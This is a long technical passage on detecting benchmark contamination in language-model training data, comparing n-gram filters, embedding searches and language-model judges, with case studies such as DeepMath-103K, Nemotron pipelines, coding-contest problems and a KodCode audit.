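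Mathematical notation causes a similar problem. If normalisation deletes operators and brackets, the equations f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y) and f(x − y) = f(x) − f(y) both become "f x y f x f y". Keeping the operators as separate tokens would distinguish them, but it would also make matching more sensitive to different ways of writing the same expression in LaTeX. For math data, *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on open language models from the research institute Ai2, ignores matching n-grams in which most tokens are only one character long. This avoids false matches between formulas, but it leaves few n-grams that could reveal a copy of a problem stated almost entirely in symbols.

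### Rules in use for open models

Ai2 used two n-gram filters for Olmo 3, at different stages of training. For all the post-training data, including the problems for reinforcement learning, the developers used the Tulu 3 toolkit with its recommended settings. They removed a training example if it contained at least 50% of a test item's 8-grams. They ignored n-grams made of symbols, inspected the matches for each task by hand, and excluded common phrases unrelated to the task's content. The 50% rule would remove both edited versions of the marble problem, which have containments of 53% and 76%.

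The other filter is decon, which Ai2 built for much larger amounts of text. Ai2 ran it on the data for midtraining and for the following stage, which extends the length of text the model can handle. In midtraining, the model trains on selected text and worked solutions after general pre-training. Ai2 did not run decon on the pre-training data because the developers expected memorisation to be strongest near the end of training.

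Decon first samples n-grams from each training document at a regular interval, called the stride, and looks them up in an index of benchmark n-grams. When it finds a match, it moves outward in both directions and counts how many neighbouring n-grams also match. If the resulting score is high enough, it removes the document.

Sampling makes the search faster but can miss short matches. With a stride of s, a run of matching words always includes a sampled n-gram if it is at least n + s − 1 words long. For 5-grams sampled every five words, the minimum is nine words. The marble problem with "taken" has matching runs of 12 and 11 words on either side of the change, so the first phase would find it with these settings. Whether decon then removed the document would depend on the score.

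A copy of decon's documentation on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, gives an example with 30 GB of web text. The tool searched 5.16 million documents in about three and a half minutes, including the time to build the index, and flagged 1,851 of them. One was a long page of physics exercises, with a benchmark question about a plano-convex lens partway through. The Jaccard similarity between the page and the question would have been close to zero because of the surrounding text.

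The developers also corrected the tool for particular benchmarks. The first version missed SQuAD v2, a reading-comprehension test, because of a preprocessing error. It also failed on DROP, which asks short questions about long passages. They solved this by comparing the question, answer and passage separately, and using matches in the answer or passage as supporting evidence when the question was short or edited. On multiple-choice tests, matching the letters A to D had produced false positives, so they matched the full text of the answers instead.

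A claim that a model's training data are decontaminated should specify the training stage, because a developer may use different filters for different data. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open language models, lists benchmark decontamination as a step in preparing pre-training text. Many of the coding tasks for the models' reinforcement learning come from a separate collection of GitHub pull requests, so checking only the pre-training text would not cover them.

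*Learning on the Job* (2025), a paper on choosing reinforcement-learning problems to suit a target task, adds an answer check. Its training data combine DAPO's problem set with MATH, GSM8K and several coding sets. Shared 12-grams serve only to find candidates. A candidate counts as contaminated if it also shares a 32-gram with a benchmark problem, or if the sequence similarity of the two texts, which measures how much text they share in the same order, is at least 0.75. The developers remove a math problem only if its answer also matches the benchmark's.

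Both edited marble problems are too short to contain a 32-gram, but each shares a 12-gram with the original and has a word-level sequence similarity of about 0.96 to it. The rule removes the copy with "taken", because its answer is also 1/3, and keeps the variant with 8 red marbles, because its answer is 14/33. But the answer check would also keep a copy that asks for m + n, because 4 doesn't match 1/3, and the puzzle about powers of two, because a formula doesn't match a number.

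### Measured error rates

Most developers choose n and the threshold by inspecting examples, and few report how often the resulting rule is wrong. Xin measured this for math sets. Two reviewers, who did not know what any filter had decided, labelled 594 pairs of training and benchmark problems. They agreed on 89.4% of the pairs, and a further review settled the rest. A pair counted as contamination if the problems were equivalent, even if worded differently, or if the training text revealed the benchmark's solution. A problem with changed numbers and a different answer did not count.

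Precision is the share of flagged pairs that are really contaminated, and recall is the share of contaminated pairs that a rule flags. Xin computed both for a calibration group and for a held-out group with different benchmark problems and three training sets that the calibration group did not include:

| Rule | Group | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match after normalisation | Calibration | 100% | 9% |
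| Exact match after normalisation | Held-out | 100% | 7% |
| Exact or lexical match | Calibration | 18% | 26% |
| Exact or lexical match | Held-out | 70% | 30% |

The lexical rule flags a pair if the 13-gram coverage is at least 50% or the MinHash estimate of Jaccard similarity is at least 0.7. It would wrongly flag the marble variant with 8 red marbles, which has a 13-gram coverage of 67%.

The large gap in precision between the two groups suggests that a rule that works on some training sets can fail on others. Part of the gap may be chance, because each reviewed pair stands for a different number of similar pairs in the full data, so a few labels can change the result considerably. Across all 16 sets, the lexical rule would remove 1,021 training problems, or 0.06%, so little training data would be lost even if many of these were false positives.

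Xin could calculate recall only among pairs that at least one search method, including a search by embeddings, had already proposed. The true recall may be lower because this calculation omits contaminated pairs that every method missed. But developers routinely screen RLVR sets before releasing them, so the easiest copies may already have been gone, leaving mostly reworded problems for the audit to find. The same filter could therefore catch a much larger share of the overlap in a raw collection of contest problems.

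The main weakness of n-gram matching, at any setting, is that it can miss reworded problems. *Soft contamination*, a study of the Olmo 3 training corpus, found widespread semantic duplicates of benchmark problems, which typical n-gram filters fail to detect.

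## How do embeddings and language-model judges find reworded problems?

A filter for reworded problems has to compare the meaning of two texts, even if they share almost no words. Developers usually do this in two steps. A program first computes an embedding for every training problem and every benchmark problem, and uses cosine similarity to pick out the pairs that seem closest in meaning. A language-model judge then checks whether the two problems in each pair are the same.

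The embedding search reduces the number of pairs the judge has to check. Judging every pair in Xin's audit would have taken about 3.3 billion judgements, while comparing two embeddings takes only a little arithmetic. Missing a real match is a worse error for the search than proposing a wrong candidate, because the judge should reject wrong candidates but never sees the matches that the search missed.

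### What an embedding captures

For two embeddings a and b, the similarity is:

cosine similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of corresponding numbers in the two lists, and |a| is the square root of a · a.

A good embedding has to capture more than which words a problem contains. Suppose each word has its own direction, at right angles to all the others, and a problem's embedding is the sum of its words' directions. The marble problem and its rewording about an urn share six distinct words, and their cosine similarity is only 0.26. Changing "drawn" to "taken" in the marble problem gives a similarity to the original of 29/30, or about 0.97, and so does changing 6 red marbles to 8.

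A neural network can do much better on the urn problem. Developers typically train embedding models on pairs of texts with the same meaning, moving the embeddings of each pair together and those of unrelated texts apart. The model learns to place an urn of balls close to a box of marbles. But this training does little to separate a version with 6 red marbles from one with 8, because the two share a topic, a structure and nearly all their words. A search engine should treat them as close.

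Changing a condition causes the same difficulty. If the marble problem said "with replacement" instead of "without replacement", the answer would change from 1/3 to 9/25, but most of the text would stay the same. A variant with a different answer can therefore score higher than a true rewording.

### Why one cut-off does not suit every topic

A developer could skip the judge and remove every training problem whose similarity to a benchmark problem exceeds a chosen threshold. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (2026), an audit of how language models depend on other models, describes such a filter for NVIDIA's Nemotron models. The filter uses the embedding model Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B to remove examples with high cosine similarity to problems from four coding benchmarks, including LiveCodeBench. The audit notes that the embedding model thus determines which data stay in the set.

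The right cut-off is hard to choose because unrelated questions resemble each other more in some topics than in others. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) shows this for MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. A cut-off of 0.8 may work for abstract algebra but makes reworded sociology questions hard to find. At 0.4, the filter would flag many unrelated algebra questions. Contest mathematics probably has the same problem, since elementary probability exercises reuse the same few objects, such as boxes, marbles and dice.

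Weerawardhena, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report*, compared the matches from embeddings alone with those that a judge confirmed. The report describes a cybersecurity chat model from Cisco, but the researchers also searched general training sets for math and coding benchmarks. They raised their cosine cut-off to 0.8 to reduce false positives. Even so, embeddings flagged far more than the judge confirmed in most cases:

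| Training set | Benchmark | Exact match | Embeddings alone | Confirmed by judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 fine-tuning data | GSM8K | 0% | 83.0% | 4.4% |
| Tulu 3 fine-tuning data | MATH | 0% | 52.6% | 5.3% |
| Tulu 3 fine-tuning data | HumanEval | 0% | 100% | 46.3% |
| OpenOrca | GSM8K | 0% | 90.6% | 0.8% |
| Open-Platypus | MATH | 97.8% | 99.8% | 91.0% |

The percentages are shares of each benchmark. HumanEval consists of 164 short Python programming tasks. The researchers say the judge checked a subset of the high-similarity matches, so the last column may be too low. But the gap for GSM8K is very large, probably because school word problems about prices, ages and quantities read alike.

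Open-Platypus is a useful check because its developers disclosed that it contains MATH problems. Exact matching found 97.8% of the benchmark there, but the judge confirmed only 91.0%. A two-step search can miss copies that exact matching, a much simpler method, finds, so it makes sense to run both.

### The first two-step filter

Yang and colleagues proposed combining the two steps in 2023, under the name LLM decontaminator. Their algorithm starts from the benchmark:

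1. For each benchmark item, it retrieves the k training items with the most similar embeddings.
2. It puts the benchmark item and each retrieved item into a fixed prompt, and asks a strong model such as GPT-4 whether one might be a rewording of the other.
3. The judge answers "True" or "False", and the algorithm records every pair that gets "True".

The researchers also wanted to know whether training on reworded items raises a benchmark score. They had a language model rewrite test questions, then fine-tuned other models on the rewritten versions:

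| Model | Benchmark | Score before | Score after training on rewordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | GSM8K | 28.7 | 95.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | MMLU | 54.8 | 85.9 |
| CodeLlama 13B | HumanEval | 36.0 | 81.1 |

For comparison, GPT-4's reported HumanEval score is 67.0. Llama 2 13B also scored 80.9 on the English MMLU test after training on Chinese translations of the questions and options.

These experiments show that a model can learn a benchmark's answers without seeing the original wording, but the gains can't be used to estimate the effect under RLVR. Fine-tuning shows the model the desired output directly, and in the MMLU experiment the models went through the rewritten test 16 times. The "before" scores for MMLU and GSM8K were also measured with five worked examples in the prompt, while the fine-tuned models got none.

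To compare detectors, Yang and colleagues used three MMLU subjects. They assembled 200 pairs of questions, 100 of them made up of a question and its own rewording and 100 random. They scored each detector by F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A score of 1 is perfect, and random guessing gets 0.5 on these pairs. Results for two of the subjects were:

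| Detector | Algebra, reworded | Algebra, in Chinese | US history, reworded | US history, in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-gram overlap | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| English embeddings | 0.985 | 0.179 | 0.805 | 0 |
| Multilingual embeddings | 0.934 | 0.939 | 0.111 | 0.985 |
| LLM decontaminator | 0.960 | 0.990 | 0.970 | 0.980 |

Both embedding models used a cut-off of 0.5. Switching to the multilingual model solved the problem with Chinese, but detection of reworded history questions in English almost completely failed. The LLM decontaminator was the only method to score at least 0.94 on every kind of rewording, including those for sociology. It also did best on HumanEval tasks rewritten in C, scoring 0.974, while the better embedding model scored 0.774.

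The comparison is a harder test for n-gram matching than a real training set would be, because the rewriting procedure checks each new version with a detector such as n-gram overlap and tries again if the detector flags it. The zeros are therefore largely a result of that procedure. The comparison is also an easy test for the judge, because random pairs contain few near misses. A judge that wrongly accepted the variant with 8 red marbles could still have scored well.

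Yang and colleagues then searched real data and found rewordings of 79 of MATH's 5,000 test problems (1.6%) in its own training split. For instance, a test problem about how many three-digit positive integers are multiples of 11 appears in the training split as how many positive three-digit numbers are divisible by 11. MathInstruct, a larger training set that draws on MATH, contained rewordings of 769 test problems (15.4%).

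### Starting from each training problem

To build DeepMath-103K, He and colleagues searched in the opposite direction, using the method of Toshniwal and colleagues (2024), who had created the training set OpenMathInstruct-2. For each question in the raw pool, they retrieved the five most similar items from the combined test sets of 14 benchmarks. The openly available model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct then compared the question with each of the five. They discarded the question if the model judged any of the five to be identical to it or a paraphrase of it.

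Suppose the pool contained the urn problem and a benchmark contained the marble problem. The search might retrieve the marble problem and four other probability questions. Ideally, the judge would mark only the marble problem as a match, and the urn problem would be removed from the pool. If the pool contained twelve different rewordings, each would get its own search and could be removed the same way.

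With 2,869,000 questions and five candidates for each, the method needs up to 14.3 million judgements, which makes it expensive. He and colleagues report spending $138,000 on GPT-4o fees and 127,000 GPU-hours on the whole project, including difficulty ratings and answer checks. They decontaminated the pool before rating difficulty, so they judged many easy questions that they later dropped, but they avoided paying for six GPT-4o ratings of each contaminated question.

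Comparing every question with five candidates also gives the judge five chances to make a false match. If it wrongly accepts a share p of unrelated pairs, and its errors are independent, the chance of discarding a clean question is:

1 − (1 − p)⁵

For p = 1%, this is 4.9%, or about 141,000 questions in a pool of this size. A leaked question usually has only one true match among the five, so the extra comparisons add false positives without helping the judge detect the copy.

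The match described earlier between a forum question about a 20 × 20 grid and an AIME 2024 problem about paths with four turns is a false positive. The embedding search reasonably returned this pair, since both problems involve counting grid paths. The judge, which was meant to identify identical questions and paraphrases, then wrongly accepted it. Comparing the answers, 137,846,528,820 and 294, would have exposed the difference, but the pipeline did not verify answers until a later stage.

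He and colleagues present this pair as evidence that comparing meanings works better than matching words. Comparing meanings does find problems that word matching would miss, but this pair also shows that a judge can label two problems as the same when they share only a setting.

The published DeepMath-103K pipeline adds about 8,000 easier problems from SimpleRL, another RLVR set, after the filtering stages, so the procedure described here applies to the other 95,000.

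### Starting from each benchmark problem

Searching from the benchmark side, as Yang and colleagues did, requires far fewer judgements. Checking five candidates for each of the 1,949 benchmark problems in Xin's audit would take 9,745 judgements, regardless of the training set's size. That is about 1,500 times fewer than the maximum for DeepMath-103K, which makes it more practical to use a stronger judge.

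The disadvantage is that the search stops at k candidates. Suppose a training set contains twelve wordings of the marble problem that students posted on forums. With k = 5, the judge checks only five and flags them all, but the other seven stay in the set. Deduplicating first would help only if it identified the rewordings as duplicates.

Altered variants can also push a real match out of the search results. A training set might contain dozens of exercises about drawing two marbles from a box, with different numbers of red and blue ones. If five of these have embeddings closer to the benchmark problem than the urn version does, the judge receives only the variants. This is less likely when searching the benchmark for matches to each training problem, because the matching benchmark problem then competes only with other benchmark problems, which are far fewer.

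One confirmed copy of each problem is enough to estimate what share of a benchmark has leaked. Yang and colleagues used k = 1 when they found that the synthetic training set CodeAlpaca contained rewordings of 21 HumanEval tasks, or 12.8%. But to clean a training set, a developer has to find every copy, because the model can earn rewards on any that remain. Repeating the search after each round of removals would find the seven remaining copies of the marble problem. The program would also have to exclude pairs the judge had already rejected to get past the variants.

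*AgentMath* uses embeddings without a judge. For its fine-tuning data, it computed similarities to the evaluation sets with the embedding model gte-large and removed the five most similar samples. If this means five for each benchmark problem, it removes at most 300 samples for the 60 problems of AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. The rule removes five samples regardless of how many are copies, so it deletes five problems that aren't copies when the training set contains no copy of a benchmark problem, and leaves seven copies when there are twelve. For the reinforcement-learning data, *AgentMath* describes the same strategy with a similarity threshold of 0.6. This threshold can't be compared directly with the cut-off of 0.8 used by Weerawardhena and colleagues, because similarity scales differ between embedding models.

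People can also replace the judge if there are few enough candidates. *Rufus-Air* used an embedding search to compare its fine-tuning data with recent AIME and HMMT contests and GPQA-Diamond, and the developers read every training sample that was highly similar to a benchmark problem. This review, an exhaustive 8-gram check and the removal of borderline cases took out 658 more samples, bringing the total removed to 4,187. The developers still say that n-gram and embedding filters can't rule out all leakage.

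Some recent projects still rely on matching words. *K2-Horizon* looks for a shared 8-gram, and about 172,000 of the 197,149 matches it lists as removed score 0.95 or higher, which the developers describe as near-exact copies. We would expect this method to find mostly such copies, so we can't infer from this result whether reworded copies are rare in the same data.

### The Nemotron 3.5 pipeline

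In October 2026, NVIDIA described a much more elaborate filter in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a report on two openly released language models. It covers the data for both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and has four stages:

1. **Normalisation.** The program reduces each training sample to its problem statement and strips text that recurs throughout a data set, such as formatting instructions.
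2. **Candidate retrieval.** It compares the sample with every benchmark question in two ways. Verbatim overlap is containment, measured with 8-grams and 13-grams. Semantic overlap is the cosine similarity of their embeddings, computed with Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B.
3. **Verification.** A judge, Claude Opus 4.6, reads each shortlisted pair, gives it a label and rates how serious the overlap is.
4. **Removal.** The pipeline removes a sample if the judge finds severe contamination with any benchmark question.

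The semantic comparison splits both texts into 512-byte windows, starting a new window every 256 bytes, and takes the highest similarity between a window from one text and a window from the other. This helps when a short problem sits inside a long prompt, because an embedding of the entire prompt would mix the problem with the text around it. The marble problem is 130 bytes long, so at least one window will always contain all of it.

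For each benchmark question, the program shortlists the 20 samples with the highest combined score, plus the top two on each measure. It sends a pair to the judge only if the semantic overlap is at least 0.75 or the verbatim overlap is at least 0.5. The cut-offs are permissive because the judge makes the final decision.

The judge assigns each pair of problems one of six labels. Four count as contamination: direct copy, paraphrase, answer leakage and method leakage. Answer leakage means solving the training problem gives the benchmark's answer, perhaps as an intermediate step. Method leakage means the same method solves both problems and only surface details or numbers differ. The other two labels are for pairs that share only a topic or style and for unrelated pairs. The judge also rates severity from 0 to 4, and the pipeline removes samples with a contaminating label and a rating of at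 least 3.

This definition is broader than the one He and colleagues gave their judge. The marble variant with 8 red marbles is not a paraphrase, but it fits the description of method leakage, so whether the filter removes it would depend on the severity rating. Two developers can therefore use the same kind of filter and still disagree about what counts as the same problem.

The pipeline removed 20,671 samples, about 0.09% of the data. Of these, 14,793 were for fine-tuning and 5,878 for reinforcement learning. They matched 1,808 benchmark questions, or 6.0% of the total, in 22 of the 30 benchmarks. Most of the matched questions, 1,254, came from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The filter also matched about 125 problems from MATH-500, a quarter of that benchmark. Several of these appeared in the training data in Chinese, and in some versions the answer was a quantity derived from the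 original one, such as the sum of a fraction's numerator and denominator.

That averages about eleven removed samples per matched question. A single search with k = 5 could have found at most 9,040 samples for these 1,808 questions, fewer than half of those removed. NVIDIA's longer shortlist was therefore useful, though a question with more than 24 copies could still exceed it.

The 30 benchmarks do not include AIME, LiveCodeBench, or Apex-Shortlist, a set of competition math problems. NVIDIA reports scores on LiveCodeBench and Apex-Shortlist, but the removal figures provide no evidence about overlap with either. Some of the data may have passed through other filters, such as the one that *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* records for LiveCodeBench.

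NVIDIA also tested the method on artificial contamination. It altered questions from Terminal-Bench 2.1 (a set of command-line tasks) and GPQA Diamond in 13 ways and at several strengths, then mixed them with unrelated questions from similar benchmarks. The judge identified 87.5% of the altered Terminal-Bench questions and 79.1% of the GPQA ones, with one false positive among 12,763 unrelated questions. Semantic overlap alone found 61.2% and 47.4%, respectively, with a cut-off that flagged no unrelated questions.

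Some alterations were much harder to detect than others. These are the shares that at least one of the three signals (verbatim overlap, semantic overlap or the judge) recovered:

| Alteration | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim copy | 100% | 100% |
| Paraphrase | 97.2% | 93.2% |
| Translation | 94.7% | 79.4% |
| Keeping only the beginning | 90.2% | 68.8% |
| Restating the problem more abstractly | 73.6% | 65.0% |
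| Deleting words | 67.1% | 55.3% |

The lower figures are partly due to how the test counts errors. It treats every altered question as contaminated, even when the alteration removed too much for anyone to identify the original.

In another respect, the test is easier than real data. The 9,702 altered GPQA questions come from 198 originals, or 49 for each. A shortlist of 24 can hold fewer than half of those, so a single search with the production settings could not reach the reported recall of 79.1%. That figure mainly measures how well the judge recognises contamination once it sees a pair. In the full data, roughly 23 million samples based on the 0.09% figure, retrieval has to find the right pairs first. The false-positive test is stricter, because the developers chose unrelated questions from the same field that are hard to tell apart from the originals.

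NVIDIA acknowledges that retrieval limits the whole pipeline. A contaminated sample stays in the training data if it doesn't make a question's shortlist or if it falls below both cut-offs. The filter also compares only problem statements, so it can't detect overlap in answers or other accompanying material.

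## What is different about coding-contest problems?

A contest problem contains much more than a question and an answer, so a developer has to decide which parts a filter should compare. Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, collected 22,000 problems to train two of NVIDIA's Nemotron models. For each problem, they gathered the statement, the time and memory limits, and any official test cases, auxiliary files and reference solutions, then packaged these so that a program could run and grade new solutions.

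An invented task shows how the text is usually arranged:

> A row of n boxes holds marbles. The list a gives the number in each box. Alice empties k neighbouring boxes. Find the largest number of marbles she can get.
>
> The first line contains the number of test cases t (1 ≤ t ≤ 10000). The first line of each test case contains two integers n and k (1 ≤ k ≤ n ≤ 200000). The second line of each test case contains n integers, the elements of a. The sum of n over all test cases does not exceed 200000.

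The first paragraph is the story. The second is the input section, which explains how the program will receive its data and how large the numbers can be. A published task would also describe the output and give a few small examples with their correct results. Tests hidden from contestants determine whether a program passes and, in RLVR, what reward it gets.

The limits on input size affect how hard a contest problem is. A program that adds up every group of k consecutive boxes from scratch may need about ten billion additions when n is 200,000 and k is 100,000. A faster program keeps a running total, adding the next box and subtracting the one that leaves the group. If n were at most 100, the slow program would also pass. Changing one number can make a problem much easier while leaving nearly all its text the same.

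### Shared input sections and changed stories

Contest sites reuse the wording of their input sections. *Learning on the Job* includes a task from CodeElo, a benchmark of Codeforces problems, about combining pairs of numbers with the exclusive-or operation. The task is unrelated to adding up boxes, but it also contains the words "the sum of n over all test cases does not exceed", which are enough to produce three matching 9-grams.

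Longer shared passages cause more trouble. After normalisation, the invented task has 30 words of story and 56 words of input section. Suppose it belongs to a benchmark, and a training set contains one of these four tasks:

| Training task | 13-gram containment, whole text | 13-gram containment, story only | Shares a 32-gram? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 100% | 100% | Yes |
| Find the k-th smallest number in a list, with the same input section | 59% | 0% | Yes |
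| Find a shop's best k days of sales in a row, with the same input section | 59% | 0% | Yes |
| The same shop task, with a newly worded input section | 0% | 0% | No |

The shop task is the marble task with a different story, while the task about the k-th smallest number is unrelated. If both have the same input section as the marble task, a filter that compares whole texts gives them the same score and, at a threshold of 50%, removes both. A filter that compares only the stories keeps both.

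Embeddings or a language-model judge could find the shop task, just as they can find reworded math problems. But a judge that treated every shared algorithm as contamination would also remove many different tasks whose solutions use a running total.

### Comparing examples, solutions and tests

A problem's examples can reveal a copy even after someone has rewritten the statement. Two authors could independently write a problem about adding up neighbouring numbers, but they are unlikely to choose the same seven numbers as an example. A filter that discards the examples along with the input section loses this evidence. But anyone who rewrites the statement can also change the examples, so different examples don't prove that two problems are different.

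Solutions to contest tasks often share code even when the tasks are unrelated. *Learning on the Job* prints two programs that a model wrote for the CodeElo task, one before training and one after. Both start by reading all the input, splitting it into pieces and looping over the test cases, as do many programs for other tasks. A filter that matches runs of code would need to ignore this part. It could also miss copied tasks, because one task can have many correct solutions that share little else.

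A developer could instead run each task's reference solution on the other task's tests. If both solutions passed, the tasks would probably be equivalent, even if their texts had nothing in common. This works directly only when both tasks use the same input format. A program that reads one list at a time, for example, would need small changes for a site that sends t lists. Some tasks also accept several correct outputs, so a simple comparison of outputs could reject a correct program.

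Tests can also be too weak for this comparison. In *CodeHacker*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) used a language-model agent to search for inputs that make incorrect programs fail. The original tests for 2,000 tasks from CodeContest+, a collection of contest problems with generated tests, rejected only 84–86% of the incorrect programs. Adding the agent's tests raised this to about 96%. A program for one task could therefore pass another task's tests without solving it.

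Weak tests also change what a model learns from a leaked task. A leaked math problem usually has the same reference answer in training and in the benchmark, but a leaked coding task may have different hidden tests in each. If the training tests miss a bug, RLVR can reinforce a program that fails the benchmark's tests. When Shi and colleagues graded several models' programs with their stricter tests, the share that passed fell by 1.7 to 3.5 percentage points.

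### Rules for ignoring boilerplate

The filter in *Learning on the Job* flags a training task that shares a 32-gram with a benchmark task or closely resembles one. It removes a flagged math problem only if the answers also match, but coding tasks have no short answer to compare. Instead, the developers keep a coding task if it matches several tasks in the same benchmark, because the shared passage is probably boilerplate.

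This exemption would keep the unrelated task about the k-th smallest number in the problem set, because that task shares twenty-five 32-grams with the marble task but would also match any other benchmark task with the same input section. However, the exemption can also keep an exact copy of a benchmark task. Suppose the benchmark contains the marble task and another task with this input section. A word-for-word copy of the marble task shares 32-grams with both, so the rule as written keeps it.

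Paired tasks create the same risk. Codeforces often publishes an easy and a hard version of a problem, with nearly identical statements but different limits. A leaked copy of the easy version could stay in the training set because it matches both versions in a benchmark.

A safer rule would ignore the shared n-grams and compare what remains. The marble task has 74 different 13-grams, 44 of them entirely within the input section. If the filter discarded those 44 because they also occur in another benchmark task, 30 would remain. An exact copy would match all 30, and the unrelated task would match none. The list of exceptions in the *Phi-4 Technical Report* works similarly.

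How often the exemption causes a mistake depends on which text the filter compares. The developers extract a separate description of each coding task so that the formatting of its examples won't affect how they choose training tasks. If they also ran the decontamination filter on these descriptions, it would find much less shared boilerplate. Their account of the filter doesn't specify whether they did.

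Missed copies matter more here than in ordinary training because the method chooses practice tasks for their relevance to the benchmark. It selects about 1,000 tasks from roughly 265,000. A random selection would include any particular leaked task with a probability of about 0.4%, but a selection based on similarity to the benchmark is much more likely to include it.

On CodeElo, this targeted practice raised Qwen3-8B's score from 13.7% to 29.3%, while training on 1,000 random tasks raised it to 22.7%. We would expect a gap if targeted practice works, so the gap isn't a sign of leakage. But the comparison can't separate the benefit of related tasks from the benefit of any copies the filter missed.

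When deduplicating, the developers also drop a coding task if another task covers at least 95% of its distinct tokens, compared with 80% for math. The higher threshold makes sense because unrelated coding tasks can share much of their vocabulary through their input sections.

### Matching problems by address

Contest sites give each task its own web address, which usually contains an identifier such as a contest number and a letter. Two records with the same identifier refer to the same task, even if one is a translation or has a rewritten story, so a check can match identifiers instead of wording. Math sets often lack such identifiers, so Huang and colleagues had to trace problems by their text.

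Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Nemotron-Cascade*, combined the two approaches for the reinforcement-learning data of NVIDIA's Nemotron-Cascade models. They used 9-gram filtering and matched the problems' raw URLs to remove duplicates and prevent contamination. One of their sources, DeepCoder, overlaps heavily with LiveCodeBench, so there was probably contamination to remove. After further checks of tests and difficulty, 9,800 problems remained. The paper doesn't report how many each check removed.

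A 9-gram filter can remove far too much from coding data. For the models' supervised fine-tuning data, Wang and colleagues dropped any example that shared a 9-gram with a test item from a coding benchmark. AtCoder, one of LiveCodeBench's sources, usually introduces a task's data with the ten-word phrase "Input is given from Standard Input in the following format", which contains two 9-grams. Unless the filter strips such phrases first, a single benchmark task containing this one would make it remove every training task that also contains it, even clean ones. The exemption in *Learning on the Job* is meant to avoid removing clean tasks, but it risks leaving in copies that the 9-gram rule would catch.

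Matching problems by web address makes few false matches but can miss copies. A Codeforces problem can have one address on its contest page and another in the site's archive. Codeforces also runs paired contests for stronger and weaker participants, in which the same problem can appear under two contest numbers. Other sites republish problems under their own addresses. Comparing raw addresses misses all these copies, so a developer should first convert the addresses to a common identifier, using a list of known duplicates where one exists. Problems without an address still need a text comparison.

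Ficek and colleagues collected problems separately for each competition and year, so they had contest labels from the start. They excluded all problems from two of their test contests: the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school students, and the 2025 finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC). They also excluded all problems in the LiveCodeBench Pro benchmark and deduplicated the remaining data against all three.

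Excluding a contest by name doesn't require a similarity threshold, so it avoids most of the problems with text matching. The later deduplication is still necessary because the collection also draws on online programming platforms, which may carry copies of the contest's problems under other names. The paper doesn't give a method or threshold for the deduplication, so it is hard to judge how well it would find reworded copies. The exclusions also cover only the new fine-tuning and reinforcement-learning data, not the data used to train the models the researchers started from.

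Labels also help when a developer splits one collection into training and validation sets. IOI problems have subtasks, which give partial credit for solving the problem under easier limits. A random split could put one subtask in the training set and another in the validation set, although both share a story and need related solutions. Ficek and colleagues kept all subtasks of a problem together when they split 3,219 problems into 2,847 for training and 372 for validation. They used the validation problems to choose which version of the model to keep.

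Wang and colleagues applied a broader exclusion for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which models fix reported bugs in real software projects. They removed every training task from any code repository that appears in the benchmark, even if the task concerned a different bug. This prevents a model from practising on the same code in this stage of training, but it also discards many legitimate tasks. For contest problems, the same rule would exclude an entire contest site.

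### Training on one site and testing on another

Shi and colleagues test this kind of separation in a reinforcement-learning experiment. They train models on CodeContest+ problems, grade solutions with a copy of Codeforces' official compiler setup, and evaluate the trained models on 287 AtCoder problems from LiveCodeBench. They treat gains on the AtCoder problems as evidence that the models learned to reason about algorithms instead of overfitting to the training set.

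If every training problem comes from Codeforces and every benchmark problem comes from AtCoder, the two sets can't share a record, and a training problem is unlikely to copy an AtCoder statement by accident. A mixed training collection would still need a check of each problem's source. Even with separate sources, the base model may have seen AtCoder problems in earlier training.

Different records can still contain the same task. Many contest problems combine a few standard techniques, so authors can independently write equivalent problems. One site could publish the marble task and the other the shop task. Even if the sites format their input differently, a model that practised on one task would need to change only a few lines of its program to solve the other.

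Separating sites makes text matches easier to interpret because tasks from different sites share less standard wording. Two Codeforces tasks can share dozens of words of it, so a long match between them is weaker evidence of copying than one between a Codeforces task and an AtCoder task.

The experiment's main comparison is less vulnerable to overlap than a single benchmark score. Shi and colleagues found that models trained with their stricter tests scored higher than models trained with the original tests. If both groups trained on the same problems, any overlap with LiveCodeBench affects both, so a leaked problem would not by itself explain the difference.

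Contamination could still enlarge the difference between a model trained with weak tests and one trained with strict tests. Suppose the training set contains an equivalent of an AtCoder problem. The model trained with weak tests might learn a program with a bug, while the model trained with strict tests learns a correct one. Part of the gain on AtCoder would then come from having practised the correct solution. Checking the training set for equivalents of AtCoder problems would show whether this is a realistic concern.

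### An audit of KodCode

Address matching does not work for synthetic problems, which have no contest page. KodCode is a synthetic set of coding problems with tests. In *ReMaRL*, Shibaev, Biktimirov and colleagues (2026) audited KodCode-Light-RL-10K, a version intended for reinforcement learning, before training a small network that controls the order in which a language model fills in the words of its answer. They compared the problems with their evaluation benchmarks, which included HumanEval.

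They were highly certain about one near-duplicate. HumanEval's problem 117 asks for a function, `select_words(s, n)`, that returns the words in a text with exactly n consonants, in their original order. The KodCode problem asks for a function with the same name and inputs, and gives the same example, in which the text "Mary had a little lamb" and the number 4 return the word "little".

The reference solutions differ, so a filter that compared only the solutions could have missed the match. The function name and the example are much stronger evidence, because two people might independently think of selecting words by their consonants but would be very unlikely to choose the same function name, sentence and number.

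Shibaev and colleagues removed this problem and set aside 156 candidates in total as a precaution. They warn against counting these as 156 leaks, because the group includes uncertain matches and common elementary exercises. Leaks are hard to tell from coincidences when programming tasks are short. Many textbooks ask students to reverse a string or count its vowels, so a training set and a benchmark can contain the same exercise without either having copied the other. In RLVR, even a coincidental match gives the model practice on the benchmark task.

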